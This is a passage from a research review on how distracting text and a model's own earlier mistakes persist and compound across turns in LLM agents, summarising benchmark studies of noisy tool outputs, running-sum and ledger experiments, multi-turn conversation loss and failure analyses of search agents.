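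Averaging over all four kinds of added text could also hide an effect, because only the parallel entities are clearly hard distractors. With parallel entities alone, amplification on arithmetic was still negative for all three models, at −6.4, −0.8 and −5.2 points. On HotpotQA it was +2.0 for Qwen3-4B, +5.6 for Qwen3-32B and zero for GPT-4.1-mini. The Qwen3-32B result is the study's largest sign of amplification. The agent got 16 more questions wrong with parallel entities than on clean input, while the model without tools got 4 fewer wrong.

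#### Do extra turns matter?

The one-turn agent is a closer comparison for the full agent because it has the same tools but can't respond to their results with more calls. If extra turns amplify distraction, the full agent should lose more to distractors than the one-turn agent does.

The full agents lost more to distractors than the one-turn agents only on HotpotQA, by 0.2 to 0.9 points. On arithmetic, they lost 0.4 to 1.1 points less. Neither difference is distinguishable from chance on these figures.

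The comparison is weak because the full agents could continue after the first call but rarely did. They averaged 1.05 to 1.45 calls per question on arithmetic and 1.07 to 1.51 on HotpotQA. An agent that answers after one call has almost no later steps that a distractor could affect.

The call counts bear on Lee and colleagues' third explanation. On HotpotQA, GPT-4.1-mini made 1.17 calls per question on clean input and about 1.6 with added text, so the extra text seems to have prompted more calls, but the agent lost less than a point of accuracy. On arithmetic, it made 2.15 calls with paraphrases, up from 1.30, and its accuracy rose slightly. More calls don't necessarily mean a larger loss of accuracy, at least when the tool is a calculator or the search covers only a short text.

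There is also some evidence against over-trust. When the calculator returned the correct final answer, GPT-4.1-mini solved only 82.24% of the arithmetic problems, compared with 90.72% without tools. A model that accepted whatever its tools returned would have scored close to 100%. However, receiving the final answer after requesting an intermediate sum is a good reason to distrust the tool, so this may be a poor test of how models treat ordinary search results.

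#### What the failed trajectories contain

The researchers also sorted each of the full agents' wrong answers by the first condition in the chain where the model got that question wrong. On arithmetic, 70% to 79% of the agents' errors were on problems the same model solved without tools. On HotpotQA, only 23% to 37% were. The other HotpotQA errors were on questions the model also got wrong without tools, so tool use can't have been the only obstacle.

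A second classification is based on symptoms in the trajectory. The most common on arithmetic was too few successful calculations, which accounted for 51% to 70% of the errors. "Evidence drift", in which the agent's cited sentences matched the correct ones poorly, accounted for 16% to 24%. This category probably includes many cases where the agent used the right information, so it isn't a direct count of distraction. For example, an agent that cites a paraphrase of Natalia's sales instead of the original sentence gets a low evidence score. With paraphrases, Qwen3-4B's evidence score fell from about 85% to 19%, while its accuracy fell by less than 2 points.

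### Why the two studies might disagree

The studies used different agents, which performed differently even without distractors. Tools made Lee and colleagues' models more accurate, whereas the calculator made all three models in *Are Tools All We Need?* much less accurate. An agent that fails half the problems without distractors has fewer correct answers to lose. Comparing proportional losses only partly corrects for this, because the problems a weak agent still solves are probably the easiest, and distractors may affect those least.

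The tools differ as well. A calculator returns only a number, so its output can't contain a distracting passage, and all the added text in the arithmetic test was in the prompt from the start. A retriever can bring in more irrelevant text, and an agent that uses one has to choose a query and then decide which results to believe. The small signs of amplification in the second study came from HotpotQA, where the agents had to find their evidence in text. This suggests that amplification may depend more on search than on tool use in general, but the differences amounted to only a few questions, which is too few to establish it.

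Length could also matter. NoisyBench's long distractors contain much more text that a model could mistake for evidence than 22 short sentences do, and an agent that makes several calls has more chances to act on the mistake. The negative result therefore applies to short tasks with mild distractors. It neither contradicts nor explains Lee and colleagues' finding about longer and noisier inputs.

### Agents under noise designed to do damage

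*AgentNoiseBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested a larger and newer set of models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on tasks that needed more interaction. In two of its four task sources, τ²-bench and VitaBench, the agent serves a simulated user, for example by handling a retail or delivery request. The other two are HotpotQA and a similar question set, 2WikiMultiHopQA. The researchers ran each task four times and averaged the results.

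They divide noise into user noise and tool noise. User noise includes ambiguous or contradictory instructions, changes of topic and irrelevant background. Tool noise has five forms: failed calls, incomplete responses, wrong facts, misleading signals and redundant text. Of these five, only redundant text and perhaps some misleading signals count as distractors.

The noise is also more harmful than what an agent would meet by accident. A language model $G$ writes it by following a prompt $\theta$, and the researchers revised that prompt to do as much damage as possible to a strong reference agent, such as one based on OpenAI's o3:

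$$\theta^* = \arg\max_{\theta}\ \mathcal{L}_{\text{deg}}\big(A_{\text{ref}},\, G(x;\theta)\big) \quad \text{such that the task stays solvable},$$

where $x$ is the original message or tool output, $A_{\text{ref}}$ the reference agent and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{deg}}$ the drop in its performance. They then froze the prompt and used it for every model. This makes the comparison between models fair, but the losses are closer to a worst case than to a forecast of ordinary use.

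Wang and colleagues report an average drop in accuracy of 20.8%. The figure is a proportion rather than a number of points, as the scores in their main table make clear. Averaging its 25 rows, some of which are the same model with thinking switched on and off, gives these success rates:

| Tasks | Clean | Tool noise | User noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench | 63.6 | 41.8 | 56.5 |
| VitaBench | 41.4 | 31.8 | 33.5 |
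| Search questions | 36.4 | 29.2 | not tested |

Tool noise removed about a third of the successes on τ²-bench and about a fifth on the search questions. The researchers suggest that a model can often repair a badly worded request from general knowledge, but has no substitute for the facts a tool should have returned. This explanation best fits failed calls, which were the most damaging kind of tool noise and reduced the average score to 0.31. Redundant text and incomplete responses did less harm. Much of the overall drop therefore comes from missing or false information rather than distractors.

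Irrelevant background from the user had mixed effects. In retail tasks, it lowered the scores of all 17 models in the detailed results by about 5 to 11 points. In delivery tasks, 13 of the 17 scored higher with it. These results need some caution because, in the airline tasks, every model's score under one kind of user noise is identical to its clean score, which looks like a copying error.

#### When the noise arrives

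The researchers also added noise at the early, middle or late stage of a task, using models from four families. For most models, noise in the middle did the most harm. The researchers suggest that agents are cautious at the start and have few choices left at the end, but make firmer decisions in the middle and so treat the noise as fact.

The result suggests that agents often recover from early noise, or that early noise matters less. If distraction simply built up over the turns, early noise should do the most harm, because it has the most turns left to spread. But the middle of a task may also be when the agent looks up the records it needs, so noise there could do more damage even if its effects didn't carry over to later turns.

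The agents' uncertainty suggests more strongly that the effects of noise carry over to later steps. On clean tasks, the entropy of the agents' output fell as they worked towards an answer. With tool noise, it stayed relatively high from the middle of the task to the end. Wang and colleagues accept that this is only a correlation. An agent facing new noise at each step would also remain uncertain, even if the earlier noise no longer affected it.

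They also propose a stricter definition of success, which requires the right outcome and a valid action at every step. This excludes lucky answers, but it also counts an agent as failing if a distraction leads it astray for one step and it then recovers, so the measure can't show whether having more turns helps an agent recover.

#### Thinking models

Wang and colleagues conclude that reasoning ability and robustness are not closely related, and that thinking models are less robust than other models in most scenarios. They found trajectories in which models mistook noise for an important signal and built elaborate arguments around it.

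Their main table supports the first conclusion better than the second. With tool noise, thinking models lost a larger share of their successes than non-thinking models on the search questions (22% against 18%), but a smaller share on τ²-bench (31% against 38%) and VitaBench (20% against 26%). The two groups contain different models, but most models that appear in both also lost a smaller share on τ²-bench with thinking on. As in the single-pass experiments, reasoning seems to help on some tasks and not on others.

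#### No single-pass comparison

*AgentNoiseBench* (ICML 2026) shows that agents are vulnerable to noise, but it can't show amplification because it has no single-pass condition. Its agents lost 20.8%, and the single-pass models in NoisyBench often lost more than that to hard distractors. However, the models, tasks and noise all differ, so this doesn't mean agents are more robust. The missing condition would be easiest to add for the search questions, where the same models could read the same noisy passages in one pass, with a clean run for both the single-pass and agent setups.

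## How does a distraction at one turn persist into later turns?

A distraction can persist in two ways. The distracting text may stay in the context, where the model reads it again at every turn, or the model may write down a conclusion from it and rely on that conclusion in later turns. Experiments have mostly tested the second way, and they show that a model that has written a wrong value often keeps building on it, even when nothing else in the context supports it.

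### The page and the note

In the invented search for Clara Whitcombe, the model's note about Lisbon could mislead it even after the painter's page was removed from the context. If the model never wrote the note, the page could still cause the same mistake at turn 4, because it would still be in the context.

Morosini, Sun and Perakis (2026), in *Where Did We Go Wrong?*, draw a similar line for assistants that talk to a user. They separate the history, which records what each side wrote, from the working state, which records how the assistant interpreted it. The assistant starts with a set $\mathcal{X}$ of things the user might want and applies a constraint after each exchange. The options left after turn $i$ are

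$$\mathcal{X}_i = \{x \in \mathcal{X} : \tilde{\ell}_j(x) = 1 \text{ for all } j \le i\},$$

where $\tilde{\ell}_j(x) = 1$ means that option $x$ passes the constraint from turn $j$ as the assistant understood it.

A conclusion drawn from a distractor could persist in the same way as a misread instruction. Suppose someone looking for a flight says "Not before 6 p.m." and the assistant records this as "before 6 p.m." The assistant then rules out the right flight. Later constraints can only narrow the remaining options, so every later proposal is wrong until the assistant revises the bad constraint. The user's correct instruction is still in the history, but the assistant is working from its interpretation of it.

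### A ledger with 400 steps

In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) studied how distraction persists over a long series of very easy steps. The model gets the rules of a ledger once, in French, and then one record per message for 400 messages. Each record has a four-character code, two integers and a random token. The model answers each record with a single line containing the number of records so far, the code in capitals, the sum of the integers and a copy of the token. If the code has already appeared, it instead gives the count and reports a duplicate.

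The model needs only the current message to compute the sum. The easy way to get the counter is to read the last line the model wrote and add 1, which makes the counter carried state. If a disturbance carries over from one step to the next, it should therefore affect the counter much more than the sum.

Serval tested Qwen3-8B with its thinking mode switched off, mostly with 20 runs per condition, and repeated the main comparisons on a second machine.

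#### What the inserted text did

The main test placed a block of irrelevant prose and fake codes before every record. Each block added about 800 tokens to a prompt that had reached roughly 5,900 by step 100. The program kept the blocks out of the history, so the model saw each one only with the current record. This rules out the first route, because an old block could affect a later step only through what the model had written.

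Without the blocks, the counter made no errors in 8,000 steps on either machine. With them, it failed in all 20 runs on both. On the machine that Serval treats as the main source for this test, the chance of a first counter error was only about 0.7% per step, yet 5,072 of the 8,000 lines had a wrong count. This implies that about 97% of the lines from the first error onwards were wrong, so the model almost never got back to the right count.

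The error rate on the sums hardly changed. On the same machine, 0.77% were wrong without the blocks and 0.58% with them. On the other machine, the error rate with the blocks was 0.96 times the rate without them, with a 95% interval from 0.59 to 1.6. The blocks may have harmed the sums somewhat, but far less than they harmed the counter.

Serval's original scoring gave each line only one error label, so a line with both a wrong count and a wrong sum was labeled only as a wrong count. Under the irrelevant blocks, this hid 22 of the 44 wrong sums on the main machine, so the arithmetic looked better than it was. Serval rescored every line after an external review. Anyone who gives each step of an agent's work a single failure label could miss errors in the same way.

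#### A counter falsified once

In the main test, a new block arrives at every step, so some of the wrong counts could come from the latest block rather than from earlier errors. In a follow-up without the blocks, Serval changed one number in the history shortly after step 100, making the counter in the model's last line 10 too high, and let the run continue.

In all 20 runs, the count was still 10 too high when Serval checked it 16 to 20 steps later. The history contained about a hundred earlier lines with correct counts, followed by a sudden jump, but the model kept counting from the latest number. In a second set of runs, every later message began with a short reminder of the last valid count. In all 20 of those runs, the count returned to the right value within two steps.

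This is direct evidence for the second route, because Serval changed only the model's own words and every later count checked was wrong. It doesn't show what happens inside the model, which may treat its last line as authoritative or continue a pattern of rising numbers. The model was also told to keep a running count, so continuing from the last number was a reasonable way to follow the rules.

#### Was irrelevance the cause?

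Serval also tested a relevant block, a list of the codes that had already appeared. It seemed to help the model spot duplicates, but it harmed the counter more than the longer irrelevant block did. On the main machine, the typical first counter error came at step 18 with the relevant block and at step 114 with the irrelevant one. The rate of first errors with the relevant block was 2.6 times the rate with the irrelevant block on that machine and 2.3 times on the other, although this difference is not significant after the strictest correction for multiple tests.

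A list of codes looks like the ledger, so it might interrupt the pattern the model is continuing. To test whether the content mattered, Serval built a block in the same format with codes that never occur in the ledger. The counter failed within 200 steps in 19 of 20 runs, the same number as with the real list. The comparison was too imprecise to show that the two blocks were equally harmful, but it gave no sign that relevance mattered.

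Repeating the rules before each record also broke the counter in 6 of 8 runs on the main machine, so these results don't show that irrelevance was the cause. Extra text between the model's last line and the next record may be enough. If that is true of agents too, useful tool outputs could also disrupt carried state, since they too arrive between the model's turns.

#### Reminders under repeated disruption

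The last experiment brought back the irrelevant blocks and combined them with reminders. Each condition had 20 runs of 200 steps, half the original length. The first row comes from earlier runs on the same machine.

| Text before each record | Runs with a counter error | Lines with a wrong count |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0% |
| Irrelevant block | 15 | 37% |
| Irrelevant block, then the correct count | 0 | 0% |
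| Irrelevant block, then neutral text of the same length | 19 | 43% |
| Irrelevant block, with the correct count given once after the first error | 15 | 21% |

The neutral text rules out length as the reason the repeated reminders worked. The reminders' instructive wording may have helped, as well as the number they contained. That number came from a program with access to the true count, and an agent in the middle of a search usually has no such source.

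The model's own earlier wrong count sometimes influenced its next answer more than a single correct reminder placed directly before the next record. Of the 15 runs that went wrong in the single-reminder condition, one received the reminder too late to judge its effect. In five others, the model continued from its own wrong number right after the reminder and never returned to the correct count. One run recovered for fewer than five steps, four recovered and later failed again, and four stayed correct to the end.

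#### How far this goes

All the tests with inserted text used one small model, compressed to run on a laptop. The task was also one that a few lines of code would do better. Serval compared model sizes on the ledger only without inserted text. The counter failed in 14 of 20 runs with 4 billion parameters, in none with 8 or 14 billion, and in 2 with 32 billion. Larger models might resist the inserted blocks better, but this comparison didn't test that. The results are also weak evidence about conclusions such as "Whitcombe died in Lisbon", because a model can check those against other text, which it rarely needs to do with a counter.

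The ledger results are weaker evidence about old text that stays in the context. Even without inserted blocks, Qwen3-8B wrongly flagged more new codes as duplicates as the records piled up, from 1 of 3,860 in the first 200 steps to 39 of 3,740 in the last 200. Late in the run, there are more old codes to confuse with a new one, which resembles a context filling up with hard distractors. But the context was also longer by then, and the old codes were part of the task, so these results don't isolate the effect of distracting text.

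### When errors lead to new errors

After the falsified counter, the model correctly added 1 at every step, but to a wrong number. A separate question is whether past mistakes also make a model more likely to make new ones.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested this with a running sum. The model gets a dictionary that assigns a number between −99 and 99 to each of 100 five-letter words. At each turn it receives a word $k_t$, looks up its value $\mathcal{D}[k_t]$ and updates the total:

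$$S_t = S_{t-1} + \mathcal{D}[k_t].$$

A turn counted as correct if the model correctly updated its previous total, even if that total was already wrong, so only new mistakes counted against the model. Nearly all the models tested were almost perfect on the first turn, but even Qwen3-32B had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake. The models made almost no errors when they only looked up values or only added pairs of numbers. Much of the difficulty came from keeping a running total while doing both.

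To find out why accuracy fell, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the models' earlier answers so that a chosen share was wrong, then measured accuracy at turn 100. The more errors the history contained, the more new errors the models made. The researchers call this self-conditioning. They suggest that a model trained to predict likely text tends to follow a history full of mistakes with another mistake.

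Even with a fully correct history, the smaller models were less accurate at turn 100 than at turn 1, so length alone did some harm. Models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as Kimi-K2 and DeepSeek-V3, were nearly perfect after a hundred correct turns. But their accuracy still dropped when the researchers put errors into the history, so scaling up the model didn't remove self-conditioning in this experiment.

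#### Thinking and shorter histories

Thinking stopped earlier errors from lowering later accuracy, at least for Qwen3. With the thinking mode on, accuracy at turn 100 stayed stable even when every earlier answer was wrong. Reinforcement learning, which rewards these models for correct results, may have made them less likely to continue a pattern. Deleting the model's thinking from the history after each turn may also have helped, because the model then started each new turn without its earlier reasoning. In the reasoning the researchers inspected, the models didn't refer back to their earlier answers.

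It matters which explanation is right because Anthropic and OpenAI tell developers to send a model's reasoning back to it along with tool outputs. If deleting the reasoning is what protects a model, an agent that keeps it may be less protected. A test on Gemma3 models is consistent with this. These models continued to reason step by step only if their earlier steps stayed in the history, and they still made more mistakes as the share of errors in that history grew. But they weren't trained the same way as the thinking models, so the comparison can't establish which explanation is right.

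Sinha and colleagues also tried showing Gemma3 12B only its most recent turns, and accuracy improved as this window shrank. A shorter window removes old errors but also shortens the context, so reduced self-conditioning may not explain the whole gain. Dropping old turns works in this task because the next total depends only on the last total and the new word. In the search for Clara Whitcombe, a short window might drop the list of ferns that identified her as a botanist and keep the note about Lisbon.

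#### Signs of it in agents

Keeping a running sum is very different from searching the web, so the researchers also read annotated trajectories of real failures from three agent benchmarks. They picked out cases in which the agent kept repeating an earlier mistake or built on it. They estimate that this happened in about 20% of the failures on GAIA (questions for a general assistant), 33% on WebShop (simulated online shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (household tasks in a text-based world).

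These percentages depend on judgement, as Sinha and colleagues acknowledge, because it is often unclear in such tasks which step was wrong. Nobody reran the trajectories with the first mistake removed to test whether it caused the later ones. An agent may also repeat an action because the task is too hard for it to find a better one. The figures suggest that self-conditioning could be common in agents, but the running-sum experiment is much better evidence that it exists.

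### Wrong turns in conversation

Something similar happens when users reveal what they want bit by bit. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split each of 600 instructions from existing tests into short pieces. A simulated user gave the model at most one piece per turn.

In one problem, the model must work out how long Jay needs to build up 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour. Only the last piece of the problem states that 2 melt every 15 minutes. A model that answers before seeing that piece will give three hours. Jay loses 8 snowballs an hour to melting, so the correct answer is five hours. To reach it, the model has to abandon the answer it already gave.

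Across 15 models and six kinds of task, average performance was 39% lower when the instruction was split over several turns than when the model got it all at once. When the researchers listed all the pieces in one message, the models kept 95% of their original performance, so the loss came from spreading the pieces over several turns and had little to do with their wording. According to Laban and colleagues, the models answered too early, filled gaps with assumptions and then relied too much on their own wrong answers.

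One comparison in the study supports that explanation well. In an extra condition, the user's final message repeated all the pieces, so the model had everything it needed in one place. The table shows average scores on four of the tasks.

| Model | One message with all the pieces | Conversation only | Conversation, then all the pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 84.4 | 50.4 | 66.5 |
| GPT-4o | 90.9 | 59.1 | 76.6 |

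The final message helped. But both models still scored 14 to 18 points lower than when they received the same information with no earlier conversation, even though the conversation had given them several chances to answer. The earlier turns must have caused the loss. The model's own answers are the most likely reason, since the user's earlier messages agreed with the final list. An experimenter could test this by deleting the model's answers, keeping the user's messages and asking again.

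#### Where the loss appears

The models could often still solve the problems, but they did so much less consistently. Laban and colleagues ran each conversation ten times. Scores at the 90th percentile fell by only 16%, but the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles more than doubled, to about 50 points for the same instruction. When the models chose their words with as little randomness as possible, the gap was still about 30 points. A small difference in an early reply can evidently change how the rest of a conversation goes.

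Translation was an exception. When the user supplied a German document two sentences at a time, the two models tested translated it about as well as when they got it all at once. Each new pair can largely be translated on its own, so an earlier mistake has little effect on the next part. Similarly, the inserted text that broke the counter did not break the sums in the ledger.

The two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, lost about as much as the others. This seems to conflict with the results for Qwen3's thinking mode, but the tasks differ. In the running-sum task, each reply was a single number and the model had all the facts it needed. In the conversations, the reasoning models' replies were 33% longer on average, and longer replies tended to contain more assumptions. All of that text stayed in the context for later turns.

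Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, agree that performance drops but disagree about why. They argue that the root cause is a gap between what users mean and what models take them to mean, rather than a lack of ability, and report that their method for closing this gap reduces the loss considerably. The two explanations are partly compatible, since a misunderstanding may cause the first wrong answer and reliance on that answer may then keep the model from correcting it.

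None of these conversations contained added distractors, so the 39% doesn't measure distractor amplification. They do suggest that models have trouble abandoning an early conclusion, and an agent would have the same trouble if it drew that conclusion from a distractor.

#### Do models need their own replies?

*Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) tests whether four models do just as well in real conversations without their own past replies. Replacing those replies with one-sentence summaries, or keeping only the latest exchange, often gave answers of similar quality with about an eighth of the context. The study also found cases in which errors, invented facts and quirks of style spread from one reply to the next.

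However, 36.4% of user messages in those conversations made sense without any history, and many others needed only the previous exchange. An agent's notes are harder to omit, because they record what it has found and what it still has to look for.

### Can a model find its own mistake?

A model has to notice a mistake before it can recover from it, and early evidence suggested that models often could when asked. In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) collected questions that ChatGPT and GPT-4 often answered wrongly and then defended with false claims. When asked about those claims separately, ChatGPT recognised 67% of its mistakes and GPT-4 recognised 87%. The models seemed to make the false claims because they had already committed to an answer, an effect the researchers named "snowballing". Later work on running sums and conversations found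 related effects over many turns.

A model can judge one suspicious claim more easily than it can find the source of a failure in a long record. Sinha and colleagues told models to check their previous total at every turn and recalculate it if necessary. This helped the Gemma3 models until the extra text filled their context and their accuracy collapsed. The Qwen3 thinking models barely improved, and some of their checks introduced new arithmetic mistakes.

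Morosini and colleagues tested ways to find a model's earlier mistakes with a guessing game, in which Llama 3.1 8B asks yes-or-no questions to identify a hidden item, such as an animal. After a wrong guess, some earlier answer must have led the model to rule out the right item. The model and a separate statistical method each ranked the most likely mistakes, and the user confirmed or rejected the suspected interpretations in that order. Recovery took 41% fewer interactions with the statistical method's ranking than with the model's own.

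They suggest that whatever made the model misinterpret an answer may also keep it from seeing the mistake later. That is plausible, but the statistical method could also do better because it weighs every possible item against every recorded answer.

In the same game, starting again took about 42 further interactions on average, compared with about 20 when the user checked the model's interpretations from newest to oldest. Restarting removes the mistake, but it also discards all of the model's correct interpretations, and the model may make a similar mistake again.

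### How much recovery matters

A simple calculation shows why recovery matters so much. It is an illustration with invented rates, and it does not describe any particular agent. Suppose that an agent is either on course or off course. At each turn, an agent on course has a chance $e$ of going wrong, and an agent off course has a chance $r$ of recovering. If $x_t$ is the share of runs that are off course after $t$ turns, then

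$$x_t = (1-r)\,x_{t-1} + e\,(1 - x_{t-1}).$$

If every run starts on course and the chances stay the same throughout, this gives

$$x_t = \frac{e}{e+r}\left(1 - (1-e-r)^t\right).$$

The table shows the share of runs off course when the chance of going wrong is 5% per turn.

| Turns | No recovery | 10% recovery per turn | 20% recovery per turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 5 | 23% | 19% | 15% |
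| 10 | 40% | 27% | 19% |
| 20 | 64% | 32% | 20% |
| 50 | 92% | 33% | 20% |

Without recovery, the share of runs on course is $0.95^t$, which falls below half at turn 14. Sinha and colleagues use the same formula as a simplified starting point for their analysis. With any recovery, the share off course levels off at $e/(e+r)$, because eventually as many runs return to course as leave it. At 20% recovery per turn, that level is 20%, and the share is close to it after ten turns.

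Agents also go wrong without distractors, so distractors would cause only part of the 5%. If the rate on clean input were 2% per turn, distractors would put an extra 22% of runs off course after ten turns with no recovery, but only about 11% with a 20% chance of recovery per turn.

In practice, the error and recovery rates would change over time. Through self-conditioning, past errors can make new ones more likely, and a model may be less likely to abandon a wrong conclusion after building several steps on it than just after drawing it. Halving the recovery rate from 20% to 10% raises the long-run share off course from 20% to 33%.

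In AgentNoiseBench, noise in the middle of a task usually did the most harm. If agents recovered at a fixed rate, early distractions should do less damage than late ones, because the agent has more turns to recover. With 20% recovery per turn, for example, an agent that goes off course at turn 1 has only an 11% chance of staying off course for the next ten turns. The steps of a real task evidently differ in ways that two fixed rates can't capture.

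In the ledger, the chance of recovering from an error at each step was close to zero, and Serval observed a wrong count in 63% of the lines. With the same rate of first errors but a 20% chance of recovery per step, about 3% of the lines would have had a wrong count.

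## What happens when a distraction changes what an agent searches for?

When a distraction changes an agent's search query, it also changes what the agent reads next, and the new text may support the mistake. Records of real searches contain clear examples of this, but how many wrong answers it causes is much less clear. Most studies of failed searches show only that agents continue for a long time after a mistake. When experimenters gave agents a wrong candidate answer before the search, the pages the agents found changed no more than they do between two ordinary runs.

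### The query loop

In the invented search for Clara Whitcombe, the agent added "Lisbon" from the painter's page to its next query, which favoured pages about Lisbon over the obituary from Cork. This can become a loop. Once a query names a wrong candidate suggested by a distractor, the results favour that candidate, which gives the agent more text about it and another reason to name it again.

An agent may mistake these results for confirmation. It searched for pages about Lisbon, so it would have found some no matter where Whitcombe died. If five pages mention Lisbon, the agent may still treat them as five sources that agree Whitcombe died there.

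Agents also check a candidate by naming it in a query, so doing this isn't a mistake in itself. The query about Lisbon could have returned a page showing that the Lisbon Whitcombe painted portraits. Such a query can expose a mistake or entrench it, depending on the results and on whether the agent drops a candidate it can't confirm.

*SearchAuditor* (Liang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) documents a case in which the model Kimi K2.6 had to find the surname of a person who had an economics degree, had dreamt of living in America, and had been called ugly on social media, including by a senior from their old school. The results of its first searches included a page from a crossword-solving site, whose preview repeated details from the question and described the person as a South Sudanese economist. The model's next three queries all contained the words "South Sudanese economist". A few turns later,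 it ran three queries about one economist from that country. It gave his surname as the answer without properly confirming that he matched the description, and the answer was wrong.

The preview is a borderline distractor because, if its claim about the person's nationality was false, it was a false source rather than an irrelevant one. But its effect on the queries is unusually clear, since the question doesn't mention South Sudan.

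### How soon does an agent meet a distractor?

An agent that searches many times will probably meet a hard distractor sooner or later. As an illustration, suppose that 5% of all results are hard distractors, that each search returns five results, and that every result is independent of the others. The chance of having met at least one after $n$ searches is then

$$P(n) = 1 - 0.95^{5n}.$$

An agent can encounter a distractor without being misled by it. If each distractor had a 10% chance of misleading the agent, the chance of the agent being misled at least once would be $1 - 0.995^{5n}$, which grows much more slowly than the chance of encountering a distractor.

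| Searches | Chance of having met a hard distractor | Chance that one has misled the agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23% | 2% |
| 5 | 72% | 12% |
| 10 | 92% | 22% |
| 20 | 99% | 39% |

It is unrealistic to assume that search results are independent. Results from one search resemble each other, so distractors tend to arrive together. If 5% of searches returned five distractors each and the rest returned none, the average rate would be the same, but an agent would have only a 40% chance of meeting a distractor within ten searches. The query loop also breaks the assumption, because once an agent has named a wrong candidate in a query, more than 5% of its later results may be distractors. This doesn't affect its chance of meeting a first distractor, but it increases the number it reads afterwards.

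The 5% rate is invented and may be far too low for difficult questions. In *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents*, Liu, Mao and colleagues (2026) ran six agents on BrowseComp-Plus, a set of 830 hard questions with a fixed collection of about 100,000 documents, in which people have marked the documents relevant to each question. Each search returned five results, and in 50% to 70% of search episodes (a search plus any pages opened before the next one) the agent retrieved no relevant document. Searches that miss the relevant documents tend to return hard distractors, so the agents must have met them often, yet the best agent answered 74.1% of the questions correctly.

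### Locating the decisive error

Liang and colleagues studied failed searches. They gave eight open models tools to search the web and open pages, then ran them on questions from five benchmarks, including BrowseComp and SEAL-0. Of the 3,288 runs that ended with a gradable answer, 1,674 were wrong. They kept the 1,243 wrong runs that they could diagnose from the record.

The critical step in a run is the earliest decision at which the failure became established, so that correcting it would have left the right answer within reach. To find this step in each run, Claude Opus 4.6 read the record along with the right answer and suggested where the error might be. One of four annotators, all from the research team, then checked the suggestions and made the final choice. The annotators also marked the neighbouring messages that would have been equally good choices, and this span averaged 4.3 messages.

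The critical step is always one of the model's own messages. When a search returned misleading text, the annotators chose the message that requested the search if the request was a mistake, and otherwise the first message that misused the text. They therefore attributed the failure to the model's decision even when a distractor prompted it.

Annotators labelled the critical step in each run by reading carefully, without correcting that step and rerunning the agent to check. Only one annotator labelled each run, so the study does not measure how often two people would have picked the same step.

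Liang and colleagues also assigned each failure a single main cause. The last column of the table shows how far into the run the critical step typically occurred.

| Main cause | Share of failures | Median position |
|---|---|---|
| Handled candidates badly, for example by settling on one too early | 27.2% | 50% |
| Never searched for or inspected the key evidence | 22.8% | 40% |
| Accepted a candidate that broke a condition in the question | 19.1% | 84% |
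| Relied on a source without checking it | 16.5% | 59% |
| Attached a fact to the wrong person or thing | 11.3% | 62% |
| Answered without support | 3.0% | 100% |

The crossword case is an example of relying on an unchecked source, and confusing the two Whitcombes would count as attaching a fact to the wrong person. But an agent can make any of these mistakes without a distractor, so the table doesn't show what share of failures distractors caused.

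The agents made an average of 16.7 tool calls after the critical step, which was 45.4% of all their calls. In 210 runs, the critical step was the final answer, so no calls could follow it. In the other 1,033 runs, the average works out to about 20.

That is a lot of wasted searching, but we can't use it to estimate how often agents recover, because the collection contains only failures. It would exclude a run in which an agent searched for the South Sudanese economist for three turns, then dropped him and found the right person.

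A further test gives some idea of whether an agent's existing record holds it back. The researchers took 213 runs that Kimi K2.6 had failed on another benchmark, LiveBrowseComp. Starting again from the question fixed 20 of them. Resuming from the likely critical step fixed 12 with a general prompt to reconsider carefully, and 37 with specific advice about the error. The researchers suggest that a fresh start helps because the agent works without the text that led to the failure, which remains in a resumed run. This fits the query loop, but the difference between 20 and 12 fixed runs is small. For a second model, Quest-35B, starting again fixed 15 of 300 runs and resuming with the general prompt fixed 14.

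### Why another study blames retrieval

Liang and colleagues conclude that most failures come from how agents handle evidence, because the agents failed to look for it in only 22.8% of cases. Liu and colleagues seem to find the opposite. They call an error a retrieval gap if no gold document ever appeared in the agent's results, and a utilization gap if at least one did. Retrieval gaps made up 51.6% to 64.1% of errors for five of their six agents, and 48.0% for the sixth, Kimi K2.6.

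Much of the disagreement comes from these definitions. Liu and colleagues classify a failure by what the agent had found by the end, whereas Liang and colleagues classify it by the earliest decisive mistake. In the crossword case, that mistake was trusting the preview, but Liu and colleagues would call the same failure a retrieval gap if the agent never found a page about the right person.

Other figures in *SearchAuditor* support this explanation. The right answer appeared word for word in the retrieved text in only 25.0% of the failures. Among failures labelled with a cause other than missing evidence, the share still works out to only about 29%. Exact matching misses answers that are worded differently, so the true shares are probably higher. Still, many agents in both studies seem to have finished without retrieving the answer. The studies differ mainly in what they count as the cause.

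The results for some agents also depend on whether unfinished runs are counted. Liu and colleagues count runs that never produced an answer, while Liang and colleagues exclude them. Without those runs, the share of retrieval gaps falls from 56.9% to 39.0% for Tongyi DeepResearch and from 48.0% to 24.4% for Kimi K2.6. But Qwen3.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro almost always gave an answer, so unfinished runs can't explain their results.

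Liang and colleagues also discarded 431 runs in which a fault in the search environment kept the evidence from appearing. Counting all of them as failures to look for evidence would have raised that category only to 43%.

Another difference is that Liang and colleagues' agents searched the open web instead of a fixed collection, but this probably doesn't explain the lower figure. When Liu and colleagues ran four agents on 200 open-web questions, retrieval gaps made up 68% to 88% of errors. But a language model judged whether each agent had gathered enough facts, so these shares aren't directly comparable with the others.

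#### What the queries show

Liu and colleagues would record a retrieval gap if a query loop kept the gold document out of the results. On the 366 questions where some agents retrieved a gold document and others did not, the agents that did were right 73.8% of the time, and the others 2.2%. All six agents used the same search tool, but the average share of gold documents they found ranged from 52.0% to 78.7%, so the difference must come from how they searched.

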